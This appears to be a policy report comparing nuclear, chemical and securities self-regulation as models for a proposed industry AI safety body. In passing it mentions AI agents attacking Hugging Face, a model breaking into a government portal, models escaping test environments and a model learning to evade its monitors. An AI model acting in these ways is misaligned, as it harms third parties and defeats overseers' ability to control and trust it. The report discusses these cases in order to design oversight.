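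The company resisted INPO even while its reactors were shut down. At the chief executive's request, INPO assembled five people from the industry to advise on the recovery, but the company sent its plan to the NRC without properly reviewing it with them. In August 1987 Pate told a board committee that the company's fundamental approach to running reactors had not changed and was unlikely to. The next month, management told the NRC's commissioners that the problems lay mainly at the plant. The NRC's chairman, Lando Zech, rebuked them. A spokesman quoted in Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987) called it "the strongest tongue-lashing I've ever heard him give".

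INPO rated the plant 5 again that autumn. When its evaluators presented their findings in October, the chief executive asked, in effect, why they were telling him about these problems when the company had just reorganised. In December the company refused to show INPO the interviews from its internal investigation. Pate insisted that a safety organisation had an inherent right to the facts, and the company partly gave in, letting one INPO manager read the papers at company headquarters. He found about seven inches of documents and no written analysis.

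On 11 January 1988 Pate bypassed management and wrote to the board. He called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and blamed a culture, set from the top, of playing down problems. Operators and plant managers had lost their jobs, he pointed out, but nobody at headquarters seemed to have been held accountable. He asked the company to pass the letter to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and senior officials at the NRC, and supplied copies for every director. Austin forwarded it to the NRC on 29 January, saying it raised "no new substantive issues". Austin resigned on 3 February, according to Three Mile Island Alert (2019), a watchdog group.

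The NRC punished the company and decided when its plant could reopen. NRC staff also sought penalties for individual operators (Stello, 1988, *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*). In August 1988 the NRC fined Philadelphia Electric a record $1.25 million, which the company decided not to contest (Los Angeles Times, 1988, *The Nation*). In April 1989 the NRC voted to allow a restart. By then the shutdown had cost the company about $250 million (Los Angeles Times, *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*). The fine was about 0.5% of that, so the closure was a much heavier punishment.

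INPO correctly diagnosed the problem more than two years before the shutdown but could not get the company to act. Bad grades and private meetings achieved little with executives who did not accept the criticism. The letter to the board probably hastened Austin's departure, but the reactors had already been idle for nine months and the directors could see the cost.

Three years would be too long for an AI safety body to take between a first warning and a letter to the board, since a developer might release several generations of models in that time. Its membership contract could set deadlines. A first failing grade might go straight to the company's full board. If the problem remained after 60 days, the body could inform the government and the other members, and publish the grade. These rules would not have made Philadelphia Electric's executives agree with INPO, but more people would have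 known about the disagreement in 1986.

### How much credit INPO deserves

American reactors produced less than 60% of their potential output in 1980 and around 90% by the early 2000s. A typical reactor went from about seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year to fewer than one. Output is only an indirect sign of safety, but fewer emergency shutdowns give operators fewer chances to make a bad situation worse.

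The standard account of INPO's part in this is *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) by the political scientist Joseph Rees. The title refers to the plant operators after Three Mile Island, when each company's future depended on how carefully the others ran their plants. According to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, Rees considered INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. But he also identified several advantages that INPO had: it dealt with a small number of companies, regulation limited the competition between them, and the NRC was a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" that could punish a company that ignored INPO.

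In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO executive Jeff Place says the utilities' own staff deserve most of the credit for 40 years of improvement. He describes INPO, NEIL and several other organisations as part of the fabric of the industry.

INPO's share would be hard to calculate, because the NRC also tightened its own requirements after Three Mile Island and operators learned from years of running the same machines. At Peach Bottom, INPO and the NRC criticised the same failings within months of each other, so either could have caused a later improvement. A researcher would normally compare members with non-members, but every operator of a commercial reactor joined INPO. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that this problem is common in concentrated industries, where almost all the firms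 adopt a programme at the same time. SAFA would at first have only three members, too few for a statistical comparison.

INPO's secrecy has also attracted critics. In the 1980s the Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group linked to Ralph Nader's Public Citizen, sued to obtain safety reports that INPO had given the NRC in confidence. It lost in 1992, when a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold them. The argument for secrecy is that plant staff speak more freely to inspectors, and companies share embarrassing mistakes, if they expect the information to stay private. But secrecy also meant that people living near Peach Bottom could not learn in January 1986 that INPO had given the plant its lowest grade.

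INPO's secrecy was easier to defend than SAFA's would be, because a public regulator also inspected the same plants and published much of what it found. No US government agency has a comparable right to enter an AI company, so a confidential grade from SAFA might be the only outside judgment of that company.

Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, objects to INPO on different grounds. He argues that the large utilities control it and don't want to help new competitors. He also thinks being a monopoly has made it bloated and obsessed with paperwork, and complains that its chief executive gave Congress 36 pages of testimony in 2019 without mentioning cost. A body whose job is to prevent accidents will naturally care more about safety than about cheap electricity. But it can be unfair to outsiders even if it is strict with its members, and Devanney's point about newcomers resembles the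 complaint that Cohere's Aidan Gomez made about the leading AI developers.

### A code without inspectors

The chemical industry had at least as much reason as the nuclear industry to police itself. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% to 14%. People who did not live near a chemical plant made little distinction between companies. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade association, responded with a programme called Responsible Care. By October 1989, its members had ratified the programme and made it a condition of membership.

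Responsible Care consisted of ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to have procedures but set no pollution limits. A company had to reduce its waste continually but could choose how much and where, so saving office paper might count. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. A board member of the association described its approach to laggards as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Critics doubted the association's threat to expel members because it had never expelled one for breaking the codes.

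Such a programme is open to two kinds of abuse. The first is adverse selection, in which the wrong companies have the most reason to join. If membership persuades customers and officials to leave a company alone, a heavy polluter gains much more from joining than a clean company, which few people were bothering anyway. If nobody checks its conduct, the polluter only has to pay dues and complete some paperwork. The second is moral hazard, in which a company may make less effort once membership protects it.

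In a 2000 study, King and Lenox tested whether peer pressure and shared advice could overcome these temptations. They used the US government's inventory of toxic releases, to which factories above a certain size must report every year. Their data covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted chemicals by toxicity, then estimated how much pollution to expect from a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry. They counted a plant as dirtier than its peers if it released more than expected.

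Chemical companies were more likely to belong to Responsible Care in 1990 if they were larger, better known or more specialised. Companies that polluted more than their peers, or that worked in dirtier parts of the industry, were also more likely to be members. This fits adverse selection but does not prove that any company joined for the reputation membership gave it, since many had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed. King and Lenox also found no evidence that dirty companies rushed to join after 1990 or that clean ones left. Members may also have appeared to pollute more because they reported their emissions more carefully.

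The industry as a whole cut its pollution faster after 1990, and its toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly 50% over the period of the study. Responsible Care's members did not speed up with the rest. In King and Lenox's main comparison, members improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for permanent differences between firms, so they caution against claiming that membership did harm. They are more confident that membership brought no benefit. Members' emissions still fell, so a trade association that looked only at those figures would have judged the programme a success.

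Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point to two weaknesses in that study. Few companies joined or left after 1990, so the more careful comparison rested on few cases. The figures for changes in output were also unreliable, because a plant whose output had fallen by a fifth might report the new level as 0.8, 8 or 80.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's own published study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), was larger and dealt with selection directly. It followed 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. To separate the effect of membership from the kind of company that joins, they looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant being studied. For example, local pressure on a company's New Jersey plant might persuade the whole company to join Responsible Care, but it would not directly make the company's Louisiana plant cleaner. If the Louisiana plant then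 performed differently from similar plants owned by non-members, membership was the likely cause. The method assumes that cleaner technology does not spread from one plant to the other, and they checked this assumption with statistical tests.

They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase equals nearly four years of lost progress. The exact figure should be treated with some caution, because their earlier working paper, which used a somewhat smaller sample, found no average effect in most versions of the analysis and a 7–9% increase in pollution per employee in a few. The size of the estimated harm depends on the method, but neither paper found that membership reduced pollution on average.

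A companion paper by the same two researchers, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), reached a different result for accidents. Using data on 2,963 plants, it estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. A simpler method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave an estimate of only 0.66. Even the smaller effect would save about $180 million a year.

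The difference may arise because an explosion damages the company's own factory and can injure its staff, whereas most of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. Companies may follow voluntary advice when it protects them too. By the same reasoning, an AI developer should welcome help in preventing the theft of its models. It has less reason to accept a costly rule against a danger that would mainly affect the public, such as a model helping someone design a weapon.

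### What outside certification changed

The industry had begun to reform the programme by the time these later studies appeared. Voluntary peer review started in 1996, but it did not record legal violations or measure emissions. In 2002 the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, announced a new management system with compulsory outside certification. An industry representative responded to King and Lenox's findings in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) by pointing out that the old codes had been replaced. King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, his and Lenox's research had played a direct role in the reform.

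Certification began in 2005, and every member had to complete its first audits by the end of 2007. Accredited auditing firms visit a company's headquarters and some of its plants, and the certificate lasts three years. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) explains that the auditors check whether a company has a system for setting and meeting environmental goals. The standard does not specify how clean a plant has to be.

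Third-party certification seems to have made little difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions from members' plants with those from other plants before and after certification, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no statistically discernible effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made the same comparison for the number and severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities and also found no significant effect. Both studies could have missed a small benefit, but certification clearly did not transform the programme.

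These results weaken the case for certifying AI companies' processes, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy recommend. A chemical company could have excellent procedures on paper and pass its audit while polluting more than its neighbours. The auditors in Gujarat had to measure the pollution itself. An AI safety body that certifies processes should also check results, such as how often models escape their test environments, how long the company takes to notice, and whether outside testers can get past its safeguards.

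### The conditions that INPO had

INPO and Responsible Care differed in the quality of their inspections and in the circumstances of their industries. The table compares these circumstances with those of frontier AI.

| | Nuclear operators, 1980s | Chemical makers, 1990s | Frontier AI developers, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company's accident hurts the others | Yes | Yes | To some extent |
| A regulator can stop a member's operations | Yes | Not for breaking the industry's code | Not routinely in the United States |
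| A common insurer reads the inspection reports | Yes | No such arrangement in the programme | No |
| Members compete for customers | Very little | Yes | Intensely |

**Shared blame.** Both industries had a disaster that damaged companies with no part in it, yet Responsible Care was weak, so shared blame can lead an industry to create a safety body without making that body effective. Nash compared the environmental codes of American trade associations and observes that they appeared only in industries that citizens and officials distrusted. King and Lenox point out that Responsible Care's members shared a reputation. A trade association can protect a shared reputation by improving the public's opinion instead of its members' conduct, which helps to explain the program's weakness.

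When one frontier developer causes an accident, the others share less of the blame than reactor operators would. After the attack on Hugging Face, California sued OpenAI and not its competitors, and a customer who lost confidence in OpenAI could switch to Anthropic the same day. A worse accident might change that. Australia's planned regulator would cover all frontier developers, even though the model that broke into the government's portal was OpenAI's. The companies most worried about a common backlash are probably the ones already building SAFA, and companies that doubt there will be one will stay out.

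INPO never had to threaten a shutdown, because everyone knew that the NRC could order one. Responsible Care had much less legal backing when it began. Laws and regulations covered only 13% of the activities in its codes in 1988, but 75% by 2002, when the association redesigned the programme. By then the codes added little to what companies already had to do.

No regulator has the NRC's powers over American AI developers. The government made Anthropic disable its Fable 5 model, but it used export controls, which were not designed to enforce safety rules and are hard for companies to predict. A predictable power to halt a release would worry developers far more than a fine. Peach Bottom's two-year closure cost about $250 million, which OpenAI takes in in less than a day and a half if its revenue is near the reported $70 billion a year.

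The regulator also needs its own sources of information. At Peach Bottom, the decisive facts came from General Electric engineers, who could report them to an agency able to act the same day. If SAFA receives a similar tip, it can pressure the company and perhaps publish, but the company may keep running its models.

**Electricity companies faced little competition for customers.** In the 1980s most had a monopoly in their own area, and state officials set their prices. A manager in Pennsylvania could tell one in Georgia about a faulty valve without losing business, and could usually recover the cost of fixing it through customers' bills. Many states began opening their electricity markets to competition in the late 1990s, after INPO had had nearly twenty years to establish its habits. INPO survived, which suggests that such a body can survive competition among its members once its habits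 are established.

AI developers would be setting up a safety body while already competing for the same customers and staff. An honest account of how a model learned to evade its monitors might also reveal how the company trained it. SAFA could reduce this risk by taking reports in confidence and passing on only the warning and the remedy. The cost of delay would be harder to deal with, because developers have no captive customers to whom they can pass it on.

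### Whether an insurer could play NEIL's part

Of these conditions, a common insurer is the one AI companies could come closest to creating themselves. An insurer can charge careless customers more, make them bear part of each loss, require certain precautions and refuse to pay if they broke the rules. In theory, it has a commercial reason to do all this well.

Insurance can also make companies less careful, because the insurer pays for the damage. Cristian Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to prevent it outweigh this effect. Those efforts often fall short. Insurers have underpriced risks to win customers from each other, and some have encouraged clients to tick boxes or hide information to avoid liability.

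Trout thinks insurance would help most with catastrophes that harm people other than a company's customers, because unharmed customers may not punish the company. He proposes that one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the developers, cover a few major companies for catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. A sole insurer would not be tempted to compete for business by being lenient. He does not expect the companies to set this up unprompted, so he proposes a law that would require the cover and bar a company from buying it from an insurer it owns outright, which would amount to insuring itself. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an insurer that could benefit from more demand for such cover, though he states that it did not pay for the research.

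NEIL's example supports his point about the mutual, but it also shows some difficulties. A wrecked reactor is the owner's loss, and a long shutdown is expensive even if nobody is hurt. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the immediate damage was to another company. An AI insurer would therefore mainly cover developers' liability to others. Unless courts held developers responsible, it would have little to pay and little reason to be strict.

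A mutual with three owners would also spread the risk badly. If they shared a $6 billion claim equally, each would pay $2 billion, and two of them would be paying for a rival's mistake. That would give them a strong reason to inspect one another, but it might also discourage them from joining. Google, for example, might decide that it could bear the loss alone. American reactor owners do not have that choice because the NRC requires them to carry property insurance, so even NEIL's influence depends partly on the law.

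SAFA could still copy the condition that NEIL imposed on Philadelphia Electric. Members would instruct SAFA to send every inspection report to all their insurers, including any that cover their directors against lawsuits. The reports would help insurers set prices without decades of accidents to study. Companies could agree by contract to share them before any mutual insurer existed. But a developer with a bad report could look for an insurer that did not ask to see it, so the arrangement would work only if all the main insurers insisted on the same condition.

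## Enforcing with powers granted by law: the US brokers' body

A US brokerage firm that gets a bad report from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) has no rival body to join, and almost no firm may deal in securities with the public unless it belongs to FINRA. The Straits Times reported that SAFA's founders took FINRA as their model. But FINRA's power comes largely from laws that Congress passed between 1938 and 1983, and companies cannot give themselves such powers in a founding document.

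### How membership became compulsory

The Maloney Act of 1938 let securities dealers form associations to police themselves, supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), then four years old. Thousands of small firms traded outside the stock exchanges, and the senators behind the bill reasoned that the SEC would have to grow enormously to watch them all itself. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered under the Act in 1939. It became FINRA in 2007, when it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange.

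Joining NASD was voluntary at first, but staying out was expensive. The Act allowed the association to forbid its members to give non-member dealers better prices than the general public. Non-members therefore lost the usual trade discounts and could hardly take part in selling new shares. Congress had to permit this expressly because competitors who agree to deny discounts to outsiders would normally risk an antitrust suit. In 1983 Congress required nearly every firm that trades securities with the public to join.

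The better argument for copying FINRA in frontier AI is that the industry can pay for expertise that a government agency struggles to hire. The senators' argument from numbers does not apply, because an agency would have only a handful of developers to watch.

### Who controls the rules

FINRA needs the SEC's approval to put an important rule into force. It files a proposal with the SEC, which publishes it for comment and normally has 45 days to approve it, reject it or begin a longer review. The process can take 240 days. The SEC must approve a proposal that is consistent with securities law, so it cannot reject one merely because it would prefer a different rule. It can change FINRA's rules later. Some proposals, such as new fees, take effect as soon as FINRA files them, but the SEC can suspend them within 60 days.

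The SEC can also bring its own case against a broker, take over enforcement from FINRA or cancel FINRA's registration. It rarely needs to use these powers. William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC when the Maloney Act passed, said that under self-regulation, government would keep the shotgun "behind the door".

An AI body's emergency rules could not wait 240 days, so its supervisor would have to review them after they took effect.

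### One firm's case

FINRA examines the riskiest firms every year and the others at least once every four years. Its staff can demand records and sworn testimony. They cannot issue subpoenas, but a firm that refuses can lose its membership for the refusal alone. If the staff think a firm has broken the rules, they usually tell it what they plan to allege and invite a written reply. Most cases end in a settlement, in which the firm accepts a sanction without admitting or denying the findings.

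Alpine Securities, a small firm in Utah that handled penny stocks, did not settle. In August 2019 FINRA's enforcement staff filed a complaint accusing it of misusing customers' money and securities and charging unreasonable fees. Alpine had replaced a $100 annual account fee with one of $5,000 a month. In March 2022 a panel of one FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry ruled against the firm. It ordered Alpine to repay about $2.3 million, stop the practices at once and leave FINRA.

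Alpine appealed to the National Adjudicatory Council, a FINRA committee with members from inside and outside the industry. The council can reduce or increase a sanction. A firm that loses there can appeal to the SEC, which considers the case afresh, and then to a federal appeals court. Traditionally, an appeal to the SEC put a fine on hold but left an expulsion in force, so a firm might win after it had closed.

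In 2023, while Alpine's appeal to the council was pending, FINRA's staff opened a second, expedited case. They alleged more than 35,000 violations of the order to stop and asked for Alpine's immediate expulsion. Alpine went to court to prevent this, and the resulting dispute about FINRA's powers was still going on in 2026.

The procedure gives a firm several chances to correct a mistake, but it is slow. Nearly seven years after the complaint, Alpine was still contesting FINRA's authority. An AI safety body that copied every step would need a way to restrict a dangerous model in the meantime.

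### Why expulsion works

An expelled broker can no longer do business with the public, because doing so without membership would break federal law. FINRA can also bar individuals. No member firm may then employ them in its securities business, so a barred manager cannot simply open a new firm under another name.

FINRA seldom has to expel a firm. It expelled 16 in 2018, six in 2019 and two in 2020, out of about 3,500. Sanctions on individuals are much more common. In 2020 FINRA barred 246 people and suspended 375. The threat of expulsion helps to explain why firms answer questions they would rather avoid and pay their fines, which came to $74.2 million in 2025.

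Fines alone would have much less effect on a frontier developer. FINRA imposed its largest fine, $57 million, on the trading app Robinhood in 2021. Based on its reported revenue, OpenAI takes in that much in about seven hours.

FINRA also has the advantage of size. It can expel a firm without losing much of its income, and the firm's customers can choose from thousands of other brokers. SAFA would lose a third of its founders if it expelled one. Even with powers granted by law, a body that small might hesitate to use expulsion, its strongest sanction, and its members would know that.

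### What FINRA and its predecessor missed

NASD's worst failure came from policing Nasdaq, a market it also owned. In 1994 Nasdaq dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. That year the finance professors William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers almost never used odd eighths for 70 of the 100 heavily traded stocks they examined. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices, from which dealers profited, at 25 cents or more.

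An SEC investigation concluded in August 1996 that dealers had coordinated their quotes and pressured those who did not go along. NASD had seen signs of the practice years earlier and done little about it. The SEC found that the dealers had too much influence over the association, and censured it. NASD promised to spend an extra $100 million over five years on surveillance and enforcement. It had already begun to separate its regulatory staff from the Nasdaq market, which it later sold. It also gave outsiders more seats on its board. Public members now outnumber industry members on FINRA's board.

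Professors could expose the pattern because they had the dealers' quotes. Nobody outside the AI companies has comparable records of how models behave in internal use, so if the companies captured their safety body, outsiders might take longer to notice. The body should publish enough data for researchers to check its work.

Both FINRA and its supervisor, the SEC, failed to detect the fraud run by Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of Nasdaq, before it collapsed in December 2008. FINRA and NASD had regularly examined his brokerage, but he ran the fraud through an investment advisory business, which lay outside FINRA's authority. A committee of FINRA's board concluded in 2009 that the examiners had nevertheless come across facts they should have pursued. The SEC did have authority over advisers, but its inspector general found that it had received several detailed complaints about Madoff over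 16 years and had never properly checked whether his trades took place.

After the scandal, FINRA asked Congress for authority over investment advisers but did not get it. This gap in FINRA's authority is another reason not to limit an AI body's inspectors to the models that a developer intends to sell.

FINRA has also struggled with brokers who offend repeatedly. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) used its public records to follow American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and they were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Roughly half lost their jobs after an offence, but 44% of those found another in the industry within a year. The firms that hired them tended to have worse records. Some of the recorded cases are settled customer disputes, which do not prove misconduct, but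 the fivefold difference is too large to dismiss.

A rule that took effect in 2022 deals with firms that employ many such brokers. FINRA identifies members with far more recorded misconduct than others of their size and can require them to set aside cash that they cannot withdraw without its consent. The money can then help pay customers who win claims. An AI body could similarly impose extra inspections on a developer with an unusually high number of incidents before anyone had proved a serious breach.

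A government agency on its own might have done no better, since the SEC also missed Madoff despite having more authority and several tips. FINRA also examines thousands of firms without taxpayers' money and can punish conduct that is unethical but legal. The 1996 case is the best argument for having both bodies, because the SEC was able to investigate NASD and force it to change.

### The constitutional problem

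FINRA's *Brief in Opposition* (2025) presents FINRA as a private corporation in a centuries-old tradition of securities self-regulation. But federal law lets FINRA put a company out of business. Alpine argued that this is government power, which the Constitution does not allow a private group to use without close supervision, a rule known as the private nondelegation doctrine. Alpine also relied on the Appointments Clause, which governs how federal officers are appointed.

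On 22 November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., gave Alpine part of what it wanted. Stradley Ronon's *D.C. Circuit Ruling* explains that FINRA could not expel the firm in the expedited case until the SEC had fully reviewed the decision or the time to request a review had passed. The court thought that Alpine was likely to win on this point and that expulsion could do damage a later victory would not repair. It let the expedited hearing continue. All three judges agreed to block immediate expulsion, but they split two to one on FINRA's broader authority, according to Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024).

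The dissenting judge, Justin Walker, objected that the SEC does not control FINRA's investigations, prosecutions or first rulings. Until the SEC accepts an appeal, he wrote, FINRA "wields its enforcement powers unilaterally". Carlton Fields' *Piecing Alpine Together* calls this ironic, because earlier in the same case Walker had described FINRA's activities as controlled by the government from start to finish. That earlier description supports the objection that FINRA's officials look like federal officers who need a proper appointment, while the later one supports the objection that a private body is using public power without enough supervision.

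FINRA then changed its rules so that an expedited expulsion must wait for SEC review. On 2 June 2025, the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's wider challenge, which left FINRA's structure intact but did not rule out later challenges (Venable, *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority*, 2025). The Trump administration had opposed Alpine's petition on the narrow ground that this was the wrong case for deciding the question. A&O Shearman's *Supreme Court Declines To Hear Constitutional Challenge To FINRA’s Enforcement Powers* infers that the administration may be waiting for a better one.

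Alpine lost again on 23 April 2026, when Judge Beryl Howell dismissed most of the claims that it and another broker, Scottsdale Capital Advisors, had brought against FINRA's enforcement procedures. She ruled that their remaining claim, that they have a right to a jury trial before FINRA can penalise them, had to go directly to an appeals court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers’ Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026). Alpine's lawyer had not filed a notice of appeal when AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority* covered the ruling.

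### Horse racing as the test case

The larger question may reach the Supreme Court through a case about horse racing. In 2020 Congress set up a scheme, modelled on the regulation of brokers, to prevent doping and improve safety at racetracks. A private body, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, proposes rules, investigates violations and punishes them, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) supervises it. Owners, trainers and jockeys must register with the Authority. Four of its nine board members come from the industry and five from outside.

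In 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled the scheme unconstitutional because the FTC could approve or reject the authority's rules but not rewrite them, whereas the SEC can rewrite FINRA's. Congress then gave the FTC that power, in almost the same wording as the SEC's. That settled the argument about rules, and the Fifth Circuit (2026) now accepts that the FTC is no longer bound by the authority's policy choices. The court also rejected a complaint that the law unfairly puts people with a financial interest in charge of their competitors. Critics make a similar complaint about the leading AI developers.

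The authority's power to enforce the rules is still in dispute. On 11 June 2026 the Fifth Circuit struck down its enforcement powers, which include subpoenas, searches, suspensions and fines, according to Mondaq's *HISA Federal Litigation Update*. The court objected that the authority could enforce federal law "without the FTC's say-so", in its own earlier words as quoted in the Sixth Circuit's *State of Oklahoma v. United States*. The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky and Ohio, had upheld the same powers in December 2025, reasoning that the FTC can regulate how the authority conducts its cases and can reconsider every sanction from the beginning.

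The federal government sides with the Sixth Circuit. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (2026) gives the example of a rule that limits how often a jockey may strike a horse. The authority watches a video of the race and decides that the jockey broke the rule. An FTC judge can then watch the same video and reach a different decision, so in practice the authority has only made a recommendation.

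On 28 August the Justice Department asked the Supreme Court to hear the Fifth Circuit cases and decide the question. In a further petition, Gulf Coast Racing argues that Congress had to follow the Appointments Clause when it gave the authority its powers. That petition was pending in mid-September, when Supreme Court Report, a website that analyses the Court's docket, estimated that it had a 28% chance of being heard, compared with about 4% for a typical paid petition.

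A Supreme Court ruling against the racing authority would weaken FINRA's position but might not defeat it, because the SEC can take enforcement away from FINRA altogether. The ruling would matter just as much to any AI body with legal powers. The safest design for such a body would give its supervising agency the same control over rules that the SEC has over FINRA's, and would delay the most severe sanctions until the agency had reviewed them.

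That review would be harder for AI than for horse racing, because the agency would have to repeat tests on a model instead of rewatching a video. An agency that lacked the staff and computing power for this would have to accept the industry body's findings without checking them.

### FINRA and SAFA compared

SAFA as planned avoids the constitutional dispute because it would have no government power. It would also lack most of what makes FINRA effective. The table's entries for SAFA are based on the September 2026 reports.

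| | FINRA | SAFA |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory membership | Present: federal law requires nearly all brokers that deal with the public to join | Absent: no law requires a developer to join |
| Supervising agency | Present: the SEC approves and can change its rules | Absent: SAFA would operate independently |
| Power to fine | Present | Undecided |
| Loss of the right to trade | Present: an expelled firm cannot deal with the public | Absent: a developer outside SAFA could keep selling its models |
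| Appeal | Present: an internal council, then the SEC and a federal court | Undecided |

The lack of a supervisor is the entry most likely to change. Some of the companies' representatives still hope for a relationship with the government later, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. The founders could settle the two undecided entries themselves through a membership contract that sets fines and sends appeals to outside arbitrators.

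A contract among three companies cannot make a fourth join or take away its right to sell. The nearest substitute is NASD's position before 1983, when dealers joined because outsiders got worse terms. Large customers could each decide to buy only from SAFA's members, which would put real pressure on a developer to join and stay. If the members agreed to give outsiders worse terms, they would be doing what NASD did, but without the permission Congress gave NASD.

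## Getting governments to back the rules

Congress gave NASD its permission in 1938, and SAFA's founders would need something similar from a government. Governments can make private rules binding in several ways besides creating a new FINRA, some of which take very little new law.

### Five ways to make private rules bind

Compulsory membership is the strongest way for governments to back the rules, but it also needs the most legal groundwork. It requires a statute, a supervising agency and, in the United States, a design that can survive the constitutional challenges now facing FINRA and the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority.

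A government can instead license private verifiers and require each developer to hire one. No single body then has a monopoly, and the government can withdraw one verifier's licence without shutting down the whole system.

Governments can reward developers for complying by giving them a defence in court. A person injured by a product often has to prove that the maker failed to take reasonable care. The law could presume that a certified developer was careful, which the injured person would then have to disprove, or it could make certification a complete defence, which would end the case. Either rule would give developers a strong reason to seek certification, but people harmed by a wrongly certified model could lose compensation because of the certifier's mistake.

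Requiring compliance through public contracts takes less new law, since the government is only deciding what to buy. American agencies already do this for cloud computing through a programme called FedRAMP, under which providers typically pay an accredited outside assessor to check their security before agencies use their services. The pressure on a developer depends on how much it sells to the government, and a defence ministry that badly wants the best model may make an exception.

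The easiest way for a government to back the rules is to threaten direct regulation if the industry does too little. The threat works only while companies believe it, so a government that sets a deadline and lets it pass without acting loses influence.

### Licensed regulators that compete

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, gives the fullest account of the licensing idea. In their scheme, the government sets the results it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses several private regulators whose methods look able to achieve them. Every developer must buy regulation from one of these regulators but may choose which. The private regulator writes the detailed rules and monitors its clients. The government checks the results and suspends or cancels the licence of any regulator that misses the targets.

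Competition is supposed to produce better methods of oversight. A private regulator that found a cheaper way to detect a dangerous model could win clients without lowering its standards. It could also pay salaries that a government agency cannot. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, makes a related argument. He prefers licensing verifiers to writing detailed technical standards into law because capabilities and good practice change.

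Hadfield and Clark argue that a lenient regulator would lose its licence, because its clients would miss the government's targets. This is their answer to the concern that developers would pick the most lenient regulator, as the factories in Gujarat could pick their auditors. Regulators would compete over how to reach the targets but could not lower them.

This reply works if the government can measure the results, but disasters are too rare to measure. Suppose the target is no more than one disaster per developer every 100 years, and a lenient regulator lets its only client run ten times that risk. There is still a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that no disaster happens in five years and the regulator keeps its licence. The government would have to judge regulators on more frequent events, such as models escaping from test environments, and repeat a sample of the regulators' tests itself.

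The market would also be very small. Regulators would share perhaps five or six large developers, so one that lost a client might lose a third of its income. Assigning regulators to developers would remove the temptation to please clients, but also much of the competition among regulators.

### What the American laws say

California has enacted two laws on AI auditors. The governor approved SB 813 on 9 September 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), and AB 1405 became law the same day. Under SB 813, a state agency must set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. These organizations may take payment from the companies they assess, but the amount cannot depend on the result.

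California's SB 813 does not require developers to hire an auditing body, and the drafts reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show how the bill lost most of its incentive for them to do so. The March 2025 version gave developers immunity from civil claims over harm caused by a certified model, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) explains. A later draft replaced immunity with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. The final act makes an audit only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. That protects injured people better, but it leaves developers with little legal reason to pay for an audit.

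Under AB 1405, from 1 January 2029, only auditors on a state register may audit the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. The act's text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bars auditors from evaluating their own work or negotiating for a job with a client during an audit. The legislature dropped an earlier draft's ban on taking such a job for 12 months after the audit. Auditors must list anything they could not examine and give their report to the company, but the act does not require anyone to publish it. The state can remove an auditor that breaks the rules from the register and refer it to the attorney general.

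Illinois went further with SB 315. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. In July, DLA Piper (2026) described it as the only American AI law to require outside audits, and noted that Virginia had ordered a study of independent verification.

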